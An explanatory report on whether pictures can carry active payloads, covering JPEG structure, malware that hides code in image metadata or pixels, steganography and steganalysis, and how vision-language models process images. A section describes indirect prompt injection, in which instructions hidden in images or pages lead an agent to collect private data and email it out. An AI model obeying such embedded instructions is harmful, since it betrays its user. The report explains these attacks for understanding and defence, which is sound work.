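# Hidden instructions in image files and whether a picture can carry an active payload

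## Image files, programs and what makes a payload active

An image file is a sequence of bytes that describes a picture's width, its height and the colour of each point. A program that displays the picture treats those bytes as data, and an ordinary photograph contains no instructions for the computer to carry out. People have worried since the 1990s that a picture could carry a computer virus, and more recently that it could carry a command to an AI model. Whether they were right has usually depended more on the program that opened the picture than on the picture itself.

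In January 2019, Didier Stevens, an analyst at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, received a JPEG image that an anti-virus program had flagged on a Windows machine. This raised the question of whether the image could have infected the machine. *A Malicious JPEG?* (Stevens, 2019) reports that several scanners on VirusTotal, a website that checks files with dozens of anti-virus products, also flagged the image. Stevens listed the parts of the file and found a comment, which the JPEG format permits but JPEGs seldom contain. The comment held a command in PHP, a scripting language that many web servers run. Once the command was deleted, no scanner on VirusTotal flagged the file.

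Stevens concluded that looking at the picture could not infect Windows, because image viewers and browsers skip comments without executing them. The command was one piece of a web shell, a script that attackers often leave on a web server they have broken into so that they can give it further orders. To escape detection, they split the script over several files, sometimes over several servers. Another script fetches the piece in the picture and runs it. Anyone who finds such a file in a Windows browser's cache therefore need not worry, unless it came from a server they own, but finding it on a PHP web server means that an intruder has probably got in.

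### What a JPEG file contains

The JPEG standard (CCITT, 1992) divides a file into segments. Each segment starts with a two-byte marker. The first byte is always 255, or FF in base 16, and the second identifies the kind of segment. In most segments, the next two bytes give the length. The file holds roughly three kinds of material: headers and tables that describe the picture, metadata, and compressed pixel data. The decoder, the software that turns the file into pixels, handles each kind differently.

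| Part of the file | What it holds | What a decoder does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Start-of-image marker | The bytes FF D8 | Checks for them and stops with an error if they are missing |
| Application segments | Metadata, such as the date, camera and location in the Exif format | Uses a few fields, if any, and skips the rest |
| Comment segment | Any bytes at all, usually text | Skips it |
| Quantisation and Huffman tables | Numbers needed to undo the compression | Keeps them for the steps below |
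| Frame header | Height, width, number of colour components | Prepares memory for a picture of that size |
| Scan header and compressed data | The picture itself | Turns it into pixels |
| End-of-image marker | The bytes FF D9 | Stops |

Later techniques in this report depend on what survives compression. A JPEG encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave-like patterns, from coarse to fine. It divides the strength of each pattern by a number from the quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number. If a pattern has strength −415 and the table has 16 in that place, the encoder stores −26. The decoder multiplies −26 by 16 and gets −416, so the original value is lost. For the finest patterns, the rounded result is often zero. Huffman coding then packs the rounded numbers into short bit strings without further loss. To rebuild the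 picture, the decoder unpacks the bit strings, multiplies by the table, adds up the patterns and converts the result to red, green and blue values.

All of these steps are arithmetic, and none treats a number from the file as an instruction, though a file can exploit a programming fault in a decoder to make it misbehave. The format also guards against content being misread as structure. The value FF can occur by chance in the compressed data, where a decoder might read it as the start of a marker, so the encoder adds a zero byte after it and the decoder discards that byte.

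A JPEG still has plenty of room for data unrelated to the picture. A single comment segment can hold 65,533 bytes, and the standard specifies only that "the interpretation is left to the application". It specifies the same for application segments, and recommends that software remove them when files move between application environments, but much software leaves them in. Bytes after the end-of-image marker are not part of the picture, and a typical viewer never reaches them. Stevens had seen PHP commands in comments, in Exif metadata and after the end-of-image marker.

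### Payloads and interpreters

A *payload* is data or instructions that someone has placed in a file to have an effect. It is an *active payload* if a program or model carries it out rather than just storing or displaying it. The *interpreter* is whatever reads the payload and acts on it. Programmers usually use that word for software that runs scripts, but here it also covers a processor, a faulty decoder and an AI model, because each can act on bytes in a file.

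On these definitions, "active" describes a file together with something that reads it, not the file alone. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* provides a harmless example, a string of 68 printable characters that anti-virus companies have agreed to detect as though it were a virus, so that customers can check their scanners without handling a real one. Opened in a text editor, the file is a line of capital letters, digits and punctuation. Run under DOS, Microsoft's old operating system, it is a working program that prints a short message. Its first byte has the value 88, which can equally well be a character or an instruction. A text editor looks it up in a table of characters and displays a capital X, while the processor looks it up in a table of operations and moves a number from memory into a register.

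Image files can also be read in two ways. A day after his first case, Stevens described a valid JPEG with a script after the end-of-image marker. The script would write a copy of Ramnit, an old Windows worm, to disk and start it. A viewer or browser just shows the picture. But Windows also has a program for running small applications written as web pages, and if that program opens the file, it ignores the picture data and runs the script. Viewing the picture doesn't run the script, so a person or another program has to open the file with that Windows program.

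Three questions therefore apply to every claim that a picture can do something:

- Where in the file does the payload sit?
- What interprets it?
- What is that interpreter allowed to do?

The security company Sucuri found attack code in the Exif metadata of pictures on a small number of websites, according to iTnews' *Malware hid in image exif metadata*. The pictures still displayed normally. The server's PHP engine ran the code only because the attackers had a separate script that used one ordinary function to read the Exif data and another to execute it. Sucuri's Daniel Cid called both functions "harmless by themselves". What the code could then do depended on the rights of the web server's account, which on many sites extend to the site's own files and database.

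Attackers still use this arrangement. Stevens's *A JPEG With A Payload* (June 2025) examines a picture containing a long run of text that encoded a Windows program library. The attacker had replaced every letter A in the encoded text with @, so standard decoding software would fail. Only an extractor, a program written to reverse the swap, could recover the library, and something else had to run it. Steganography, which hides a message so that nobody notices it, often in the pixel values, also depends on a second program.

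An anti-virus alarm shows that a file contains certain bytes, but not that anything in it will run. In *mimikatz Is My New EICAR*, Stevens (2020) tested this by adding the EICAR test string to one-pixel pictures, none of which could execute anything. When the string came after the picture, 6 of 55 scanners flagged the JPEG and 7 of 58 flagged a PNG. When it was in a JPEG comment, 2 of 57 flagged the file. The scanners that raised no alarm behaved correctly, because the string only counts as a test when it is at the start of a file. The lack of an alarm is equally weak evidence that a file has no payload, because a payload may be encoded in a way the scanner does not recognise.

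### How an AI model takes in a picture

A vision-language model, or VLM, is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text or actions. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes VLMs in general as having a visual encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers, a language model that produces the answer, and some connection between the two. Companies differ in the details, but the open models process image files in much the same way.

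Like an image viewer, the software around the model first decodes the file into a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue values. The grid does not include the comment segment, the Exif data or anything after the end-of-image marker. It may also omit part of the picture. For example, Anthropic's model Claude gets only the first frame of an animated GIF.

Next the software may resize the grid, because each additional piece of the picture takes computing time. Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, gives the example of a 3840×2160 image, which shrinks to 2576×1449 pixels for recent Claude models and to 1456×819 for older ones. OpenAI lets developers choose a setting. At "high", GPT-6 Astra receives a 2048×2048 image as 1600×1600, while the default keeps the original dimensions of all but very large pictures. Shrinking removes fine detail first, so the picture the model processes may differ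 from the one on the user's screen.

The grid then becomes small square patches. Meta's Muse Glimmer team gives exact figures for an open model in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). An image of 448×448 pixels yields 32×32 patches of 14×14 pixels each, 1,024 in all. One patch is 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. In a standard patch encoder, as Vo describes it, the software writes those values out as one long list *x* and multiplies it by a matrix *E* whose entries the model learned in training:

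*v* = *E x*

The result *v* is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the patch. Further layers add information from the other patches to each vector, so the vector for part of a letter can come to reflect the word around it. Muse Glimmer then merges patches in groups of four, which leaves 256 vectors, each covering 28×28 pixels. A last step converts each vector to 6,656 numbers, the length the language model uses for pieces of text.

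The language model now has a sequence in which some vectors came from the picture and others from typed words. *A failure of Imagination*, a study of how such models handle text in pictures, describes this step in Qwen 2.5 VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors simply go into the model's context "like the embedding of any other token", a token being one of the pieces, often a word or part of one, into which a model splits text. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. If *v*₁ … *v*ₘ are the picture's vectors and *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁ the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token:

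*p*(*t*ᵢ | *v*₁ … *v*ₘ, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)

Picture and text stand on the same side of that formula. A change in either can change what the model writes.

Some models process images in fewer steps. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), by Google DeepMind's Gemma team, describes a 12-billion-parameter model with no separate visual encoder. It puts patches of 48×48 pixels through a single matrix multiplication, adds information about each patch's position, and leaves the remaining processing to the language model. Outsiders have to guess at some of the later steps in the largest commercial models. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their resizing rules and patch sizes (28×28 pixels for Claude, 32×32 for GPT-6 Astra), but according to *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), Google has not disclosed the architecture of Gemini, its main commercial model.

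Anthropic tells developers that Claude does not parse or receive metadata from the images they send, and OpenAI says that its models do not process metadata or original file names. Decoding would have removed the PHP command in Stevens's JPEG. File metadata usually reaches a model only if the surrounding software passes it on. For instance, a photo-library application might copy the caption from a picture's Exif fields into the prompt so that the model can sort holiday photographs. The model then receives the caption as ordinary text, so whoever wrote it has added words to the prompt without changing any pixels.

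### Agents and indirect prompt injection

A VLM that only answers questions produces text for a person to read. An *agent* is an AI model that can use tools for tasks such as running code, opening web pages or sending messages. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's context, where it influences the next request. Muse Glimmer is built for this kind of work, and its designers count screenshots, charts and documents among the things an agent has to interpret. An agent may therefore take in pictures that its user has never seen.

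*Indirect prompt injection* means placing instructions in material that a model is given to process, so that the model follows them as if its user had written them. The term comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Most earlier work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues put their instructions in web pages, emails and other sources that an application would fetch automatically. In one test against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, text on the page influenced the model even when the user could not see it. They also built an example with the instructions in an image, for the models then emerging that accepted images.

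They compared this to running unknown software, because once a model acts on what it retrieves, processing untrusted data is like executing arbitrary code. The comparison fits the definition of an interpreter well, but a model is less predictable than a processor. A processor that runs the EICAR bytes as a program will print the message every time, whereas a model may follow an injected instruction, ignore it or warn the user about it, and may respond differently on the next attempt. A model is also harder to protect. JPEG uses an extra zero byte to keep picture data from being mistaken for structure, but nothing similar marks a plain English sentence as text to read and not obey. Training can make a model less likely to follow such sentences, but can't guarantee that it won't.

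The harm from an injection depends on what the model is allowed to do. If the model can only describe a photograph, a successful injection produces a false description, which may still mislead someone who relies on it. Greshake and colleagues also considered a personal assistant that can read email, look up private data and send replies. An attacker could send that assistant a message that makes it collect the data and email it out, with no person involved at any step.

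## Data hidden in pixels and the separate program that extracts it

Steganography puts a payload into the picture itself, so it adds no separate part to the file. Listing the parts of a JPEG would reveal a payload in its comment segment, like the PHP command that Stevens found, but not one hidden in the picture.

Researchers usually explain the aim of steganography with a story that Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. In Cachin's retelling (*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, 2000), Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. They may send each other messages, but the warden, Eve, sees every one and will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message. Their messages therefore have to carry the plan and still look ordinary.

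Encryption alone would not help them, because it hides only the content of a message, and Eve only needs to know that the message exists. According to *Information Forensics and Security*, a review of the field by Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), people use steganography under governments that ban encryption and in military operations. A sender can also encrypt a message before hiding it. A steganographic scheme fails as soon as someone detects that it is in use, even if nobody can read the message. A watermark, by contrast, doesn't have to be secret, and it usually carries little data. A film distributor that marks each copy to trace piracy may announce the mark, but needs it to survive copying and editing.

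### Hiding a letter in eight colour values

Each colour value in an ordinary picture is a number from 0 to 255, which takes eight bits. The last bit, called the least significant bit or LSB, determines whether the number is odd or even. Flipping it changes the brightness by one step, too little for a person to notice. The simplest form of steganography, LSB replacement, overwrites the LSBs with the bits of a message.

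The letter K is 75 in ASCII, or 01001011 in binary. To hide it in the red values of eight neighbouring pixels, the sender makes each value even for a 0 and odd for a 1.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red value before | 142 | 143 | 143 | 144 | 146 | 145 | 147 | 148 |
| Bit to hide | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red value after | 142 | 143 | 142 | 144 | 147 | 144 | 147 | 149 |

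Four of the values already had the right parity, so the sender changed only the other four. An extractor reads the new values in the same order, records 0 for even and 1 for odd, and recovers the K. It needs the positions of those values and the order in which to read them. The sender and recipient can derive that order from a secret key, which scatters the message across the picture.

A picture of 1000×1000 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 3,000,000 in all. Hiding one bit in each value stores 375,000 bytes, enough for a short novel or a small program. A sender can also use higher bits, but this disturbs the picture more. Ker's seminar talk *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (2010) showed a 768 KB bitmap carrying payloads of up to 512 KB. The lowest bits of that bitmap hold only 96 KB, so the largest payload used more than five of every eight bits.

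### JPEG coefficients and neural networks

LSB replacement suits formats such as PNG and BMP, which preserve every pixel value exactly. JPEG does not, so methods for JPEG hide the message after the lossy step, in the rounded pattern strengths (called coefficients). In the earlier example, dividing a strength of −415 by 16 and rounding gave −26. A sender who needs an odd number there can store −25. The decoder then computes −400 instead of −416, which slightly changes all 64 pixels of the block. The remaining compression is lossless, so an extractor that reads the file recovers −25 exactly.

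With modern methods, the sender also chooses where to make changes. Barni and colleagues explain that changes in blue sky or an overexposed patch are easier to detect than changes in sand, grass or trees. The sender therefore scores each possible change by how easy it would be to detect, then looks for the set of changes that encodes the message with the lowest total score.

Coding theory gives the sender that choice. Let *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ be the lowest bits of three coefficients, and let the receiver compute two message bits from them, counting 1 + 1 as 0:

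*m*₁ = *y*₁ + *y*₃, *m*₂ = *y*₂ + *y*₃

Suppose the coefficients have the bits 1, 0, 0 and Alice wants to send 0, 1. Without any changes, Bob would compute 1, 0, which is wrong in both places. Flipping *y*₃ alone corrects both. One flip is enough for any starting bits and any message, and a quarter of the time none is needed. Sending two bits therefore takes 0.75 changes on average, compared with one under plain replacement. Practical systems use much longer codes of this kind, in which many different sets of changes can encode the same message, and an algorithm finds a set with low total distortion.

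A newer approach trains neural networks to hide data. One network combines a cover image and a secret image into a picture that looks like the cover, and another recovers the secret. Some designs use a single network, run forwards to hide the secret and backwards to recover it. The secret image is usually as large as the cover, so a colour picture nominally carries 24 hidden bits per pixel, eight times as many as with LSB replacement.

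A payload this large leaves traces. Mallet (2026), in *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography*, tested several popular schemes and found that they mix the two pictures in a way that a standard method for separating mixed signals can identify. A simple test using eight numbers per image was right up to 84.6% of the time, and an older general-purpose detector was right more than 99% of the time. The extraction networks also use no key, so anyone who has the network can recover the hidden picture. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) likewise concludes that hiding an image this way "does not guarantee that its content remains private". The approach is also a poor fit for malware because the network typically recovers only a close likeness of the secret. That is fine for a photograph, but a program with a few wrong bytes may not run.

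### A definition of undetectable

"Looks ordinary" is too vague to prove anything about, so Cachin treated Eve's task as a statistical test. Let *P*C(*x*) be the probability that an ordinary cover is the image *x*, and *P*S(*x*) the probability that an image with a hidden message is *x*. The relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are:

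*D*(*P*C ‖ *P*S) = Σ *P*C(*x*) log₂ [*P*C(*x*) / *P*S(*x*)]

Cachin calls a system ε-secure if *D* is at most ε. If *D* is zero, the distributions are identical, and Eve can do no better than guess. Otherwise, *D* limits how well any detector can perform. If Eve never accuses an innocent prisoner, she must miss at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of the hidden messages, which is 93% at ε = 0.1 and 50% at ε = 1.

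The evidence of a hidden message builds up as more colour values are overwritten. As a simplified example, suppose that colour values are independent of one another and that 60% of them are odd in ordinary pictures. An encrypted message has about as many ones as zeros, so overwriting every lowest bit with message bits reduces the share of odd values to 50%. For a single value, *D* is 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5), or about 0.029, and Eve has to miss at least 98% of the messages. Because the values are independent, their contributions to *D* add up, so for 100 values *D* is 2.9 and the guaranteed share of missed messages falls to 13%. For 1,000 values, that share is about one in 500 million.

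Cachin pointed out that these guarantees depend on how accurate the model of ordinary pictures is. An encrypted message would be perfectly hidden among ordinary messages if those were strings of random bits, but, as Cachin wrote, "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption!" Nobody has an exact model of photographs, so *D* can't be calculated exactly for them.

### How much can be hidden safely

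In the toy case Alice used every value. If she overwrites only *m* of *n* values, scattered at random, the share of odd values shifts by an amount proportional to *m*/*n*. For small shifts, *D* for each value grows with the square of the shift. Over all *n* values it comes to roughly

*D* ≈ *c* · *n* · (*m*/*n*)² = *c* · *m*²/*n*

where *c* is a constant that depends on the picture and the method. Keeping *D* below a fixed ε therefore means keeping *m* below √(ε*n*/*c*). This is the square-root law: the amount that Alice can hide safely grows with the square root of the space available. In the toy case *c* is about 0.03. With 3,000,000 values and ε = 0.1, Alice can safely hide about 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, in a picture with room for 375,000. The numbers for real photographs differ, but the gap between what fits and what is safe grows with the size of the picture in the same way.

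*Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) explains the law by comparing two covers. If one has four times as many elements as the other, it can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk of detection, so each element carries half as much. Barni and colleagues note that the total payload across *n* images should also grow only with √*n*, or the warden will almost certainly catch Alice eventually.

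Ker proved that, for independent pixels, if *m* grows faster than √*n*, some detector approaches perfect accuracy as pictures get larger, and if *m* grows more slowly, every detector becomes close to useless. Ker and colleagues later extended the proof to covers in which each pixel depends on the one before it. They also tested three real hiding methods in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, and the detectors of the time performed as the law predicts.

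Not everyone accepts the square root law as a general limit. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because they rest on fairly restrictive assumptions and in other models capacity grows in proportion to the size of the cover. Much of the disagreement is about which models are realistic. Alice can hide an amount of data proportional to the cover's size if she can match the distribution of ordinary pictures exactly. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that she is unlikely ever to do this with photographs, since neither she nor the warden knows their distribution perfectly.

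The law also does not account for the content of the picture. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) finds the law unusable in practice as it stands, because a uniform picture is much less safe than a heavily textured one of the same size. The law is more useful for understanding how risk changes with size than for calculating how many bytes to hide.

### How steganalysis finds hidden data

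Steganalysis, the detection of steganography, can expose LSB replacement by counting pixel values. LSB replacement can turn 142 into 143 and back, but never 143 into 144, so the values fall into pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 254 and 255). If a photograph has 900 values of 142 and 500 of 143, embedding a full-length encrypted message leaves about 700 of each. A chi-square test, which measures how far counts depart from expected counts, can check whether the pairs across the whole picture are suspiciously even.

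Senders have two easy ways to evade the chi-square test. One is LSB matching, in which, as *Image Steganography* (2019) describes it, a value with the wrong parity goes up or down by one at random, so 143 can become 144 and the pairs no longer even out. The other is to hide a shorter message. According to *Securing LSB embedding against structural steganalysis* (2020), the test cannot detect short messages spread at random across the picture.

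Later detectors look at how pixels relate to their neighbours. They first subtract a prediction of each pixel based on those around it, which removes most of the scene and leaves a noise-like remainder where the hidden changes stand out more. Researchers used to design thousands of statistics of this remainder by hand and train a classifier on them. Since about 2017, neural networks have learned the statistics from pictures with and without hidden messages, and have improved detection of almost every hiding method. *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025) singles out SRNet, a network that learns the whole task in one system, as a milestone. These networks need different design choices from ordinary image recognition, because averaging neighbouring pixels early on, which helps to find objects, would wipe out the signal left by a hidden message.

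Detectors of hidden data are often less accurate on pictures from the internet than in the laboratory. Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* that researchers usually train detectors on curated collections, while real pictures vary in camera, settings, editing and compression. A detector trained on one source often struggles with another. False alarms are a further problem when hidden messages are rare. If one picture in a million hides a message and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real case. A company that wants to stop malware may do better to look for the program that extracts the hidden data.

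### What resizing and compression do

An LSB payload survives copying, which preserves every byte, but it rarely survives a change to the pixels. Suppose a website halves the width of the picture with the hidden K by averaging neighbouring values in pairs. The eight values 142, 143, 142, 144, 147, 144, 147, 149 become 143, 143, 146 and 148, with halves rounded up. Their lowest bits are 1, 1, 0, 0. Four values can't hold the eight bits of the K, and the bits they do hold are the result of the averaging.

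JPEG compression keeps the number of pixels but is nearly as destructive. Changing one pixel by one step alters the strength of any pattern in its block by at most a quarter. Even if half the values in the block change at random, the combined effect on a pattern is typically below 1. An encoder that divides each strength by 16 and rounds the result can discard a difference of up to 8, so the hidden changes mostly disappear, and the rounding adds larger errors of its own. At the highest quality settings, the encoder divides by 1 or 2, and some of the hidden bits may survive.

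Recovering only some of the hidden data is not enough for a program. Butora, Puteaux and Bas (2022) note in *Errorless Robust JPEG Steganography using Outputs of JPEG Coders* that a single unexpected change can make an encrypted message unreadable. If an extractor's position is off by even a few bits, it will apply the wrong part of the key to everything that follows.

Watermarks last longer because they spread each bit over many values. In the basic scheme that Barni and colleagues describe, the sender adds a faint secret pattern **w** to the picture **x** for a 1 and subtracts it for a 0:

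**y** = **x** + *b***w**, with *b* = +1 or −1

The receiver checks whether the picture as a whole correlates positively or negatively with the pattern **w**. Damage to individual values has little effect on the result, but each bit may take thousands of values to carry, so the picture can hold far too few bits for most software.

Butora and colleagues found a way for a hidden message to survive recompression with less loss of capacity. They ran pictures through the compressor that the recipient's service would use, recorded how the coefficients changed, and hid the message in a set they knew would survive. The message always stays readable, and the method worked with three common compressors and the messaging application Slack. It requires access to the compressor in advance, so it does not help when the sender doesn't know how the picture will be processed. Re-encoding is therefore a useful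 but not guaranteed defence against hidden pixel data.

### Hidden code needs an extractor

A program hidden in the lowest bits of a photograph does not run when someone opens the photograph, even if the program is complete and undamaged. The viewer decodes the pixels and sends them to the screen, but it never collects the lowest bits into bytes or passes them to the processor as instructions. For the hidden program to run, an extractor already running on the machine has to read the right bits in the right order, decrypt them if necessary and hand the result to an interpreter. Perrun, a 2002 virus that used JPEG files, also depended on an extractor. An AI model that receives the pixels would have to do the extractor's work itself.

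An attacker who can run an extractor can already run code, but some recent malware still hides its payload in a picture. In *ClickFix Gets Creative*, the security company Huntress describes attacks from October 2025 in which a website showed visitors a fake robot check or a fake Windows update, with instructions to paste a command into the Windows Run box. The command started a series of scripts that ended with a loader, a small program that starts other malware. The loader decrypted a PNG stored inside it, read the red value of every pixel, unscrambled the values into machine code and injected that code into another process. The final result was a program that steals passwords and other data.

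The malware really was hidden in pixel data, but this served only to conceal it. The PNG was already inside the loader, so it did not deliver anything. A scanner that examined the loader would not have found the final malware in recognisable form, and analysts had to work out the hiding method before they could see it. The infection began when the victim pasted the command, and Huntress recommends disabling the Run box, which stops the attack without the need to examine any image.

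Malware doesn't need the delicate methods that steganographers study. The loader uses the whole red byte of each pixel, which gives it a megabyte in a 1000×1000 picture but completely scrambles the red channel. That doesn't matter if no person ever looks at the image. Splunk's *Picture Paints a Thousand Codes* describes a loader for Quasar, a remote-control program, that carried two visibly pixelated images. The loader rebuilt a decoding module from the colour values of one image and used it to extract the data hidden in the other.

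Some attackers rely on the victim to run the extractor. Elastic Security Labs found malware hidden in SVG image files inside a fake coding test. A group aligned with North Korea had posted the test in Elastic's community Slack workspace, and developers infected their computers by running the project.

### StegoAd

The largest recent case involved malicious browser extensions. Microsoft's *Inside StegoAd* (2026) describes a campaign of 119 extensions that affected about 2.6 million users, although its conclusion counts 117. SC Media's *Microsoft dismantles StegoAd campaign using malicious Edge extensions* (2026) gives the 2.6 million as installs, which may differ from the number of users. The attackers had been active since at least 2021 and began hiding code in images in March 2024. Microsoft has removed the extensions from its store and suspended more than 90 developer accounts.

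In the image technique that Microsoft describes in most detail, the attackers added JavaScript code after the marker that ends a PNG file and left the pixels unchanged. In the earliest version, the PNG was the extension's own icon, which displayed normally in the store. Once installed, the extension read the icon as text, searched for markers around the hidden code and ran what it found. Viewing the same icon on a web page did not run the code.

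In a later version, about a dozen extensions with more than 350,000 users downloaded the PNG from the attackers' server, so the picture now helped deliver the malicious code as well as hide it. The package that Microsoft's reviewers checked no longer contained the code, and the download looked like a request for an image. The attackers also took precautions that didn't involve the picture. Extensions typically waited three days or more before acting, some acted in only 10% of sessions, and the server sent the real payload only to requests that appeared to come from an installed extension.

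The extension supplied everything else. Users had installed it themselves because it did block advertisements or translate text, and they had allowed it to read and change the pages they visited. The hidden code ran with those permissions. It replaced advertisements, redirected shopping links to earn commission, copied cookies, and stole Google passwords and two-factor codes. It did all this within the browser, and Microsoft does not describe it taking over the rest of the computer.

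Microsoft's figures suggest that the attackers could have managed without images. About 66 of the extensions, 56% of the total, kept their payload as scrambled text in their own code. When detection of PNG payloads improved, the attackers moved to WebP, another image format, and they also hid code in font files. Once the malware was running, its backdoor fetched more JavaScript from the server as plain text and ran it directly. One picture contained a 1.6 MB list of shopping sites to target and no code.

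### The Hytale installer

The other 2026 case used an image from Hytale, a computer game that players had awaited for years. In a campaign that came to light in March 2026, attackers offered the game free on a copy of its official website. *Hytale Supply Chain Attack* (Vithor, 2026) traces what happened to people who downloaded it. The 1.6 GB installer looked genuine and the game worked, but the attackers had altered the main game program so that Windows would load an extra library of theirs whenever the game started.

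The attack on the running game began with that library. It contained ordinary machine code, which Windows ran with the same trust as any other part of the game. One of the game's official images contained a hidden Java class, a piece of compiled Java code. The malware extracted the class and inserted it into a Java process that was already running. The hidden class could therefore do nothing until Windows had started the installer and then the game with its extra library, and the library had accessed the Java process.

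Here too, the picture hid the Java class. A scanner that checked the game folder for suspicious Java files would have found a game image, and the decoded class existed only in memory. Vithor's description of the chain as leaving no artefacts on disk can apply only to the decoded class, since the altered program and the extra library were both files in the game's folder. The image added little to delivery because it arrived with several gigabytes of other game material, any of which could have held the class. The image would have been harmless if a player had copied it alone to another computer.

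The hidden class's behaviour was still visible. The Java process kept a network connection open on a port that a game would not normally use, and this connection led to the investigation.

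## The JPEG virus warnings of 1994 and 2002

In 1994, somebody circulated an alert about a virus in JPEG files as an April Fool's joke. Wilson (2004), in *Images as a Threat Vector*, notes that people kept speculating about JPEG viruses for years, possibly because the files were so common.

People who understood viruses dismissed the idea of a JPEG virus because a virus is a program. It can copy itself only when something carries out its instructions, and displaying a photograph does not carry them out. Chen (1997) reported in *‘Deeyenda’ e-mail virus proves to be an empty threat* that the US Energy Department's computer security team gave the same reason for dismissing e-mail virus hoaxes.

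The real danger at the time was in programs. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (1994) describes Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups where many people found their pictures. One group held many megabytes of GIF and JPEG files "of dubious origin", along with animation programs and picture viewers. The article calls downloading any executable file from Usenet "a game of chance" because it might contain a virus, and that reasoning applies to the viewers but not to the pictures.

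Similar warnings followed, including a 1998 e-mail about "Bloat", a virus that supposedly infected music players when they opened an MP3 file. No such virus existed, but according to Sophos' *MPEG virus*, the e-mail included a lot of technical information to make it credible.

Two years earlier, Alan Olsen had responded to a picture-virus warning on the Cypherpunks mailing list. He insisted that GIFs and JPEGs contain no executable code, so they couldn't give anyone a virus. Duvos (1996) agreed that the warning was probably bogus, but pointed out that picture viewers, like most complicated software, had undiscovered bugs. Duvos suggested that someone might build a JPEG that did damage in one viewer and only produced an error message in others, though this would be "not a virus in the traditional sense".

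### How W32/Perrun worked

The June 2002 warning concerned a real program, the Windows virus W32/Perrun, which its author sent directly to anti-virus companies. McAfee, then a division of Network Associates, received its copy early on Thursday 13 June and announced it that day as the first virus to infect image files, IT World Canada reported. McAfee's British competitor Sophos had already had the virus for two days and had decided it was not worth announcing.

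Perrun had not infected anyone outside the laboratories, and McAfee rated the risk as low. According to The Register, Network Associates believed that the same person had written Perrun and Alcop, an e-mail worm that posed as a pornographic animation. The analysis by F-Secure, a Finnish anti-virus company, is consistent with this, as it says that Perrun skips any JPEG whose last four bytes spell "alco" to avoid infecting it twice.

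Perrun consisted of an executable file, which had to run first, and the code that this file added to pictures. F-Secure describes the sequence:

1. The victim runs the executable, which might arrive by e-mail or on a floppy disk.
2. The executable writes an extractor to the disk. It also changes the Windows registry, where Windows records which program opens which type of file, so that JPEGs now open with the extractor.
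3. The executable looks for JPEGs in the current folder and appends a copy of itself to each one.
4. When the victim later opens one of these pictures, the extractor copies the appended code into a new executable file and runs it. It then passes the picture to the usual viewer.

Press reports differ on whether pictures infected by Perrun displayed normally. Associated Press' *New Virus Can Infect Picture Files* (2002) says Perrun infected a picture when the user clicked on it, and that the picture displayed normally. Vincent Gullotto, McAfee's head of virus research, told another reporter that infected pictures were easy to spot because the added code corrupted them. Normal display is more likely, since F-Secure and Wilson both say the code was at the end of the file, which image viewers ignore.

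If the victim sends an infected photograph to a friend who has never run the executable, the friend's copy of Windows opens it with an ordinary viewer, so the appended code doesn't run. F-Secure states that an infected JPEG cannot infect a clean system, and Network Associates confirmed this to The Register.

Perrun therefore infected pictures but could not spread through them. It also could not send itself by e-mail or across a local network, so it could infect a second computer only if someone ran the executable there. The infected pictures gave the attacker little on the first computer, because the executable was already running there.

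Attackers could have used the pictures to send new code to computers that were already infected, a possibility Robert Lemos raised in a ZDNet report that Gary (2002) copied to a graphics forum. Lemos compared Perrun to Hybris, an earlier worm that its author could upgrade by posting encrypted additions to Usenet. An attacker could do the same with an innocent-looking photograph, and the StegoAd extensions later downloaded code in PNG files in much this way. The method did not depend on the JPEG format. Rosenberger (2004), in *Hysteria predicted for 'JPEG Processor' vulnerability*, points out that Perrun's author could have used GIFs or even text files.

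### McAfee and its critics

McAfee's Gullotto told ZDNet, "We are not saying that this is a problem," but he was much less cautious about what might follow Perrun. "Potentially, no file type could be safe," he told the Associated Press, adding that people might have to rethink sending JPEGs to each other. He saw no reason why a virus writer could not fit the whole virus into the picture, which would make the executable unnecessary. He also told IT World Canada that scanning every image would slow anti-virus products so much that companies might have to redesign them.

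The predictions drew more attention than the caveats. The Associated Press report began by calling the sharing of family photos "a potentially dangerous activity". Gary posted the ZDNet report to the forum with the warning that "even viewing one can infect your system", although the report itself explained that opening a JPEG could not infect a PC.

Users and rival companies objected within hours. Kevin Austin, who taught computer science at Fitchburg State University, wrote that "JPEG files are never executed", because applications open them as data and do not look for code in them. IT World Canada's *Users question JPEG virus, McAfee stands firm* quotes this along with a similar objection from David Stidolph, a programmer, who thought that added code might make a picture look damaged but would never run.

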